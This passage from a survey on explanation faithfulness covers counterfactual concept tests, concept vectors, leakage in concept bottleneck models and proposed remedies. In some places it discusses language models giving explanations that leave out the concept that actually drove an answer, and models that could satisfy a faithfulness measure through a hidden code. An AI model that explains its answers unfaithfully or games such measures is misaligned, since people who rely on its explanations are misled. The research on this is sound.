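Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score from 70 to 50 whenever it can tell that the applicant belongs to a certain group. It can tell from either the stated race or the name alone.

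| What the researcher removes | Score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | – |
| Stated race | 50 | 0 |
| Name | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 70 | 20 |

Someone who removed one concept at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

This probably happened with the cheerleader. Removing the statement that she was anorexic barely changed any of the three models' answers, although the question is about treating her condition. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models inferred her anorexia from other details, such as that she refused meals and insisted she was fat. Their method therefore gave explanations lower faithfulness scores for citing anorexia, even though it may well have been a real reason for the answers.

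A model can also have two independent reasons for the same answer. In the question about drugs, 54 per cent of Claude's explanations cited the people's social identities, usually as a reason not to choose between them. Claude refused just as often when the researchers removed those identities, so Matton and colleagues count this as citing a concept that had little effect. But the question was ambiguous with or without the identities, so Claude may have had two sufficient reasons to refuse and mentioned one.

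Replacing a concept works better than removing it, because the model can use the new value instead of guessing. If a CV states a different race, the model may rely on that instead of the name. But the model may also react to an unusual combination in the new CV, such as a name that is rare in the stated group. The model that rewrites the text can also change too much. For the question about drugs, GPT-4o was supposed to change only race but also changed gender, so the researchers had to treat the two as one concept. In samples of 50 rewritten questions, they found errors in 6 per cent of the bias questions and 10 per cent of the medical ones.

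Matton and colleagues plan to change correlated concepts together, as in the last row of the table. This works if researchers know which concepts to group. Otherwise, the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of concepts. Ten concepts have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) creates chains of edited texts in which concepts appear in many combinations, then uses them to estimate a graph of how the concepts affect one another and the prediction. If names and races appear in enough combinations, this could separate their effects. However, the method uses the language model under test to identify the concepts, so the graph will leave out the influence of any concept the model doesn't identify.

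## Which changes to concept models make their explanations less misleading?

A test can show that "stripes" partly stands for savannah, but the model and the explanation method stay as they were until someone changes them. The smallest change is to compute the concept vector differently. Larger changes redesign the bottleneck, model the links between concepts, or retrain the whole network after a user has rejected one of its concepts. (Rationale models have remedies of their own, such as predict-select-verify and training against an attacker, and specific warnings can help readers.)

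### A cleaner concept vector

The usual concept vector comes from a classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* proposes predicting each activation from the concept label instead. The slopes of these predictions form a pattern-based vector:

v = Cov(a, t) / Var(t),

where a is the list of activations and t is the label, 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others. A classifier gives weight to any activation that helps it separate the two sets, including activations that are only useful for cancelling noise. In the pattern-based vector, noise that is unrelated to the label averages out.

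When labels are yes or no, the formula reduces to the difference between the two sets' average activations. In the stripes example, with equal numbers of pictures in the two sets, the covariance with the label is 0.25 for stripes and 0.2 for savannah, and the variance of the label is 0.25. The vector is therefore (1, 0.8), the same as the difference of averages calculated earlier. It gives savannah less weight relative to stripes than the classifier's (4, 8.9) does, but a network that uses only savannah still gets a TCAV score of 1.0 for "stripes". Averaging doesn't remove savannah, because it varies with the label.

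The experiments support the claim about noise. The researchers found the true direction of an artefact by comparing the activations for the same picture with and without it. Pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction at every layer of the network they tested, on three datasets. They also did better on computer-drawn birds, where a single part, such as the beak, defined each class. On two of three networks, TCAV with pattern-based vectors fully detected the network's reliance on that part, while TCAV with classifier-based vectors did not. On the third, every method succeeded. However, the researchers chose the other parts of each bird at random, so nothing like savannah consistently accompanied the concept. They leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

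Pattern-based vectors are also worse at detecting whether a picture contains the concept. The researchers recommend classifier-based vectors for that purpose, for example when building a bottleneck from concept vectors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly found that average-based vectors ranked last at recognising concepts against random backgrounds.

### Passing on only yes or no

The simplest way to reduce leakage in a bottleneck is to give f only a yes or no for each concept. In the red-wing example, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 both become "yes", so f can no longer use the difference to identify the species. Independent training instead trains f on true concept values, so f never learns that 0.9 means species A and 0.7 means species B.

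How much this lowers accuracy depends on the list of concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses small pictures of clothes and accessories from ten classes. Its short list has eight broad categories such as "tops", which cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A longer list adds three concepts about the season. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

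| Concept list | Predictor given true concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | Two yes/no bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories | 60.0 | 91.2 | 52.3 and 57.7 |
| Eight categories and three seasons | 100.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 and 90.8 |

With the short list, the ordinary bottleneck scores 31 points higher than the predictor given the true concepts, so it must be using other information. The yes/no models lose that information and, with it, most of their accuracy. With the longer list, the yes/no models lose only about one point. Adding the missing concepts is therefore the best remedy when someone can name and label them, but doing so is often too expensive.

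*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for independent training. On all four datasets, it predicted concepts more accurately than the three other methods tested. Its final predictions were less accurate than those of a network without a bottleneck on news articles with pictures (97.3 versus 98.5 per cent) and on 15 bird species (66.2 versus 91.3 per cent).

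Some models described as using yes/no concepts can still leak. Those of Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, draw yes/no values at random according to the predicted probabilities, then average f's predictions over many draws. Suppose f gives species A a probability of 0.6 when the wing is red and 0.2 when it isn't. The averages are then

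0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 for a score of 0.9,

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 for a score of 0.7.

With only two species to choose from, the model picks A in the first case and B in the second, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 still affects its choice. This may matter little in practice, since both yes/no models in the clothes experiment use random draws and neither exceeded the 60 per cent that the true concepts allow. Replacing the random draws with a fixed threshold would remove the effect.

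Using yes/no concepts or independent training does not correct a concept name that misdescribes what g detects. For example, g can still infer the value labelled "leg colour" from the rest of the bird.

### A separate route for what the concepts miss

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to combine yes/no concepts with high accuracy. According to Ragkousis and Parbhoo, Havasi's model predicts the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. It also has a side channel, an unlabelled route from the input to f that carries information the concepts miss, so the named concepts are less likely to carry it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo object that people can't easily interpret the side channel, and that its contents may overlap with the named concepts. An explanation that lists only the concepts is also incomplete, as it was for the bird model with 500 extra units, which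 Espinosa Zarlenga defends as benign leakage.

Kalampalikis and colleagues try to limit how much the model uses the side channel. During training they switch it off at random, often for a large share of the steps, so that f has to learn to predict from the concepts alone where it can. With the short list of clothing concepts, adding the side channel raised accuracy from 57.1 to 92.4 per cent, and the model still predicted 99.1 per cent of the concepts correctly. They measure reliance on the concepts as

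concept share = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s),

where φ_c and φ_s are the average contributions of the concepts and the side channel to the model's predictive performance. They ask for a share above 0.5.

This average can hide large differences between classes. The side channel's output hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify fully, but it varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which share the concept "tops". So "tops" may explain most of a model's performance on average without explaining why it called a particular garment a T-shirt. Reporting the share for each class, or warning users whenever the side channel changes the prediction, would help them more.

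Kalampalikis and colleagues also let users specify which concepts may influence which classes. For example, "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes", so f can't use information hidden in the value for "shoes" to recognise a T-shirt. They measured leakage as the number of points by which accuracy exceeded 60 per cent when the side channel was absent. Without these restrictions, and with each concept predicted separately, leakage was 30 points. Making certain concepts mutually exclusive reduced it to about 8 points, and restricting the links from concepts to classes reduced it to zero. There could still have been a small leak, because the restricted models were only about 57 per cent accurate and a leak could have made up for some of their other mistakes. The restrictions also depend on users knowing which links are legitimate.

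Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but show where it occurs. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree to predict the label from true yes/no concepts. Each path through the tree ends in a group of pictures that the tree does not divide further.
2. For each group, try to divide it further using the predicted probabilities of the concepts on its path.
3. Mark any new division as leakage, and measure it by how many bits of uncertainty about the label it removes.

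In one case, the yes/no concepts couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second step separated them by whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was above 70 per cent. A user can accept this extra rule or stop at the answer from the yes/no concepts.

On a small set of handwritten digits, the method found leakage in 3 of 15 groups when g was trained without the label, and in 6 with joint training. The largest leak rose from 0.23 to 0.97 bits, and accuracy in that group from 58 to 81 per cent. Confining leakage this way lowers accuracy. With 45 bird concepts, the method identified 47.4 per cent of species correctly, compared with 46.5 per cent for yes/no concepts and 55.6 per cent for a tree that could use the probabilities everywhere. The marked rules also don't show what leaked. The probability of a solid breast pattern may differ between the woodpeckers because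 their breasts differ, or because g responds to the colour of their heads.

### Penalising extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary training doesn't enforce a bottleneck. It encourages the value for "red wing" to contain everything about red wings but doesn't penalise it for containing other information, so in principle the value could encode the whole image.

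Their minimal bottleneck adds a penalty on the information that a concept's value z contains about the input X beyond the concept C, written I(Z; X | C). Under their assumptions, this becomes a simple squared distance, and training minimises

label error + β × concept error + γ × sum of (z − target)²,

where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and β and γ set the weights. Suppose the model gives "red wing" a value of 3 for species A and 1 for species B. Both have red wings, so both should be at 3, and every picture of B adds (1 − 3)² = 4 to the penalty. The model can remove the penalty only by giving up the difference that identifies the species. Training also adds random noise to the values, which makes small remaining differences hard for f to read.

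The fixed targets also simplify concept interventions. A user who corrects "red wing" to present can set its value to 3 instead of using Koh and colleagues' percentiles.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some relevant features off the concept list and testing how well the concept values still revealed them. The table shows, in percentages, how much of the uncertainty about these features the values removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal, along with accuracy on the label. The penalty is the strongest they tried.

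| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The penalty removed all the measured leakage for the robot arm, along with most of the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues say this loss shouldn't count against the method, since the concepts couldn't justify the ordinary model's accuracy. This is reasonable if the explanation has to be complete, but few people would use a model that is wrong three times out of four. The result for everyday photographs is more worrying, because accuracy fell by three points while most of the leakage remained. The researchers acknowledge that removing all the leakage is difficult for such varied pictures.

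A weaker penalty may be more useful. On the bird dataset, a medium penalty lowered leakage to 2.8 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, but the reduction is uncertain because the measurements varied between runs. On most of the datasets with informative concepts, models with weak or medium penalties responded best to corrections, while some ordinary models got worse when users corrected many concepts.

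Even in a minimal bottleneck, a value named after one feature can be computed from another. If g predicts the tail's colour perfectly from the bird's head, the value for tail colour contains no information beyond the tail's colour, so the penalty is zero.

Moreau and colleagues train the model with a penalty based on Parisini and colleagues' score for leakage about the label. The penalty for each concept is the square of this score, but it also applies when the predicted concept reveals less about the label than the true one. They estimate the score with smooth curves so that training can gradually adjust the network to reduce it. In their news data example, the concept "athletic performance" should be high for sport and equally low for technology, music and food. Early in training, its values differed between the last three, which helped f tell food articles from music articles. By the end,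 these differences had almost disappeared.

Their model also replaces the usual single weight for each concept in f with a learned curve. The curve can level off, so that beyond a certain point more evidence of athletic performance no longer makes "sport" more likely. If f is limited to straight lines, joint training may distort the concept's value to produce the same effect. The curves alone halved the error in the concept values for news articles and reduced leakage by 30 per cent. The penalty alone reduced leakage by 73 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 98.2 to 98.0 per cent.

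| Dataset and network | Accuracy without a bottleneck | Independent training: accuracy, leakage | Curves and penalty: accuracy, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller network | 98.5% | 97.3%, 0.027 | 97.7%, 0.005 |
| Birds, smaller network | 91.3% | 66.2%, 0.032 | 79.3%, 0.026 |
| Birds, larger network | 95.8% | 72.3%, 0.025 | 85.3%, 0.045 |

The last row contradicts Moreau and colleagues' conclusion that their model leaks far less than the others on every dataset. On the bird dataset, the gain was mainly in accuracy, and the concept values were less accurate than with independent training.

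A low leakage score is also weak evidence when the model was trained to lower it. A better check is to replace the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, because the model wasn't trained to respond well to these corrections. On the news articles, this model was the only one of four whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

The score is also limited because it compares predicted concepts with labels that may be wrong. A language model wrote the list of news concepts, and other models labelled each article by measuring how similar it was to each concept's name. If these labels gave food articles a higher value for "athletic performance" than music articles, the penalty would teach the model to keep that difference.

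The score also examines concepts one at a time. Suppose two concept values each hide a random bit, and the bits match for positive reviews and differ for negative ones. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, neither bit alone reveals anything about the label or the other bit, but together they determine the label. Moreau and colleagues' model couldn't use this code, because it adds up a separate curve for each concept. A more flexible f could use it and still have a leakage score of zero.

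### Concepts that occur together

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, address concepts that are correlated with other information in the input, as stripes are with savannah. They draw a causal graph that includes unobserved influences, then remove those influences with two-stage regression, which economists use when they can't run an experiment. The technique relies on an instrument, a variable that affects the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome.

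An invented example shows the general idea. Suppose an editor tosses a coin for each photograph and adds stripes to the animal more often after heads, so that stripes appear in 80 per cent of the "heads" pictures and 30 per cent of the others. The first stage predicts stripes from the coin, and the second relates these predictions to the zebra score. If the average score is 0.4 higher after heads, the estimated effect of stripes is

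0.4 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.8.

For a network that uses only savannah, the coin makes no difference to the score, so the estimate is correctly 0.

Bahadori and Heckerman report that their method removed biases and improved the ranking of concepts by importance on both artificial and real data, and that it works with incomplete concept sets. But datasets rarely contain a randomly assigned variable to use as the instrument, so researchers have to justify their choice with assumptions about what causes what. If their causal graph omits a connection, the estimate may still be biased.

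Another group of models represents the links between concepts directly. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting "black crown" changes nothing else, although birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too. Park assumes that each picture belongs to one of several hidden groups with a typical combination of concepts. Suppose there are two equally likely groups. In the first, black crowns and black throats each have a probability of 0.9, and in the second, 0.1. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a user confirms a black crown, the probability of the first group rises to

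(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Corrections are much more effective in Park's model. After five corrections, it identified 96.9 per cent of birds correctly. An earlier model that represents the links between concepts with a table of correlations reached 87.5 per cent, and one that treats concepts as independent reached 76.8 per cent. Without corrections, the differences were much smaller (72.4, 69.9 and 67.3 per cent respectively).

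The bird data probably exaggerate the benefit. All the birds of a species have the same concept labels, so knowing the true values of a few concepts can almost identify the species, and therefore the rest of its labels. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes, with separate concept labels for each picture. On this set, accuracy averaged over all stages of correction was 51.0 per cent for Park's model and 45.2 per cent for the model with independent concepts.

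Hoffmann and colleagues add a table of correlations to an already trained bottleneck without changing the rest of the model. They tested this only on bird data, where it took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours to train a similar model from scratch. Accuracy averaged over the stages of correction rose from 95.5 to 96.8 per cent. Users can switch the table off to get the original predictions back, which could help a hospital whose regulator has approved the original model.

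Updating related concepts could prevent some of the harm that Verghese and colleagues found when users corrected one concept but not the others that usually occur with it. But the model learns the links between concepts, including spurious ones, from its training data. If the two concepts were stripes and savannah, the calculation above would raise the probability of savannah from 0.5 to 0.82 after a user confirmed the stripes, even for a zebra in a zoo. The user might then have to correct an error that the first correction caused.

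### Removing a concept and retraining

Users who recognise a spurious concept usually want to remove it from the model rather than correct it in each image. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a way to do this for models whose concepts are discovered by an algorithm. These models need no hand-written concept list, but they often learn concepts that an expert would consider irrelevant. The expert first inspects the concepts and removes the undesired ones. Retraining then aligns the model's reasoning with the expert's choices.

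Removal alone may not be enough. Suppose a model calculates

zebra score = 2 × stripes + 3 × savannah.

Deleting "savannah" leaves only the weak contribution from stripes, so the model may miss many zebras. Retraining on the same photographs could restore its accuracy by increasing the weight of "dry grass" or "blue sky", but the model would still rely on the background. Retraining therefore has to discourage that reliance as well as fit the labels.

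*Navigating Neural Space* tests one way of doing this with an ordinary image network. The researchers added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs. The trained network was 82 per cent accurate on clean pictures, but only 28 per cent when every picture had a timestamp. They then retrained it with the penalty

(∇h(a) · v)²,

which is the square of the derivative that TCAV uses, with v now the concept vector for the timestamp. The penalty is zero when a small step along v leaves the output unchanged.

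With a pattern-based vector, accuracy on the timestamped pictures rose to 69 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the best classifier-based vector. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by two points. The choice of vector mattered much less for another network, ResNet50, which reached 71 per cent with the pattern-based vector and 69 per cent with the best classifier-based one.

This repair works well for a timestamp because the researchers could add one to any picture. A vector for savannah would be harder to use. If most savannah pictures also show zebras, the vector will partly encode stripes, and the penalty will train the network to ignore stripes too.

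Somebody also has to notice the problem first. In two examples of automated hiring from Madsen and colleagues, a hospital that needed people to enter patient data accepted only applicants with programming experience, and an employer rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they didn't mention floor-buffing. Standard checks for bias wouldn't look for either requirement. Madsen and colleagues suggest using explanations to find such problems, then measuring how much harm they do and adding that measure to routine checks. An expert who removes "savannah" could similarly keep a set of zoo photographs to test whether later versions of the model still rely on the background.

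| Remedy | Failure addressed | Cost | Failure left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based vectors | Noise in the concept vector | Worse detection of the concept | Concepts that occur together in the examples |
| Yes/no concepts or independent training | Leakage | Accuracy, if concepts are missing | Names that stand for other features |
| Side channel | Pressure on concepts to leak | Part of the prediction has no name | Shortcuts through the side channel |
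| Tree-based inspection | Leakage nobody can locate | Accuracy | Unknown content of the leak |
| Penalties on extra information | Leakage | Often some accuracy | Names that stand for other features |
| Causal debiasing | Confounded concepts | Assumptions about causes | Bias from a wrong causal graph |
| Links between concepts | Corrections that don't reach related concepts | More complex model | Spurious links |
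| Removal and retraining | Reliance on a rejected concept | Expert's time and new training | Concepts nobody noticed |

### Models designed for testing

Most of these results come from data in which researchers knew the true concepts or had planted the artefact. Users without that knowledge need another way to check an explanation, and sometimes they can test its consequences directly. In drug discovery, an example given by Madsen and colleagues, an explanation may suggest which part of a genome produces a protein. A laboratory experiment can then test the suggestion, but a bank that rejects a loan application has no comparable experiment.

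Madsen and colleagues therefore want researchers to look beyond post-hoc and intrinsic explanations, and describe three new approaches. The first is to design models so that people can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did this for explanations that highlight words by training their language models on masked texts. The same idea could help with concepts. If a bird model were trained on many images of partly covered birds, researchers could test "tail colour" by covering the tail with a black patch, with less risk that the patch itself would change the model's output.

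The second approach is to optimise a model for faithful explanations. Moreau and colleagues' leakage penalty is a limited example, since it targets one cause of unfaithful explanations. Researchers who take this approach need a test that played no part in training, like the corrections used for the news articles, because a model could learn to satisfy the training measure through a code that the measure can't detect, such as the two matching bits.

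The third approach is to develop models that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Language models can already do this, but their explanations can omit the most influential concept, as GPT-4o's did with wealth in the bake-sale question. To discourage such omissions, a reward would have to depend on how the model's answer changes when someone changes each concept in the question, so that leaving out a concept that changed the answer would not increase the reward. Madsen and colleagues warn that researchers took the faithfulness of both post-hoc and intrinsic explanations for granted, and could easily do so again with these new approaches.
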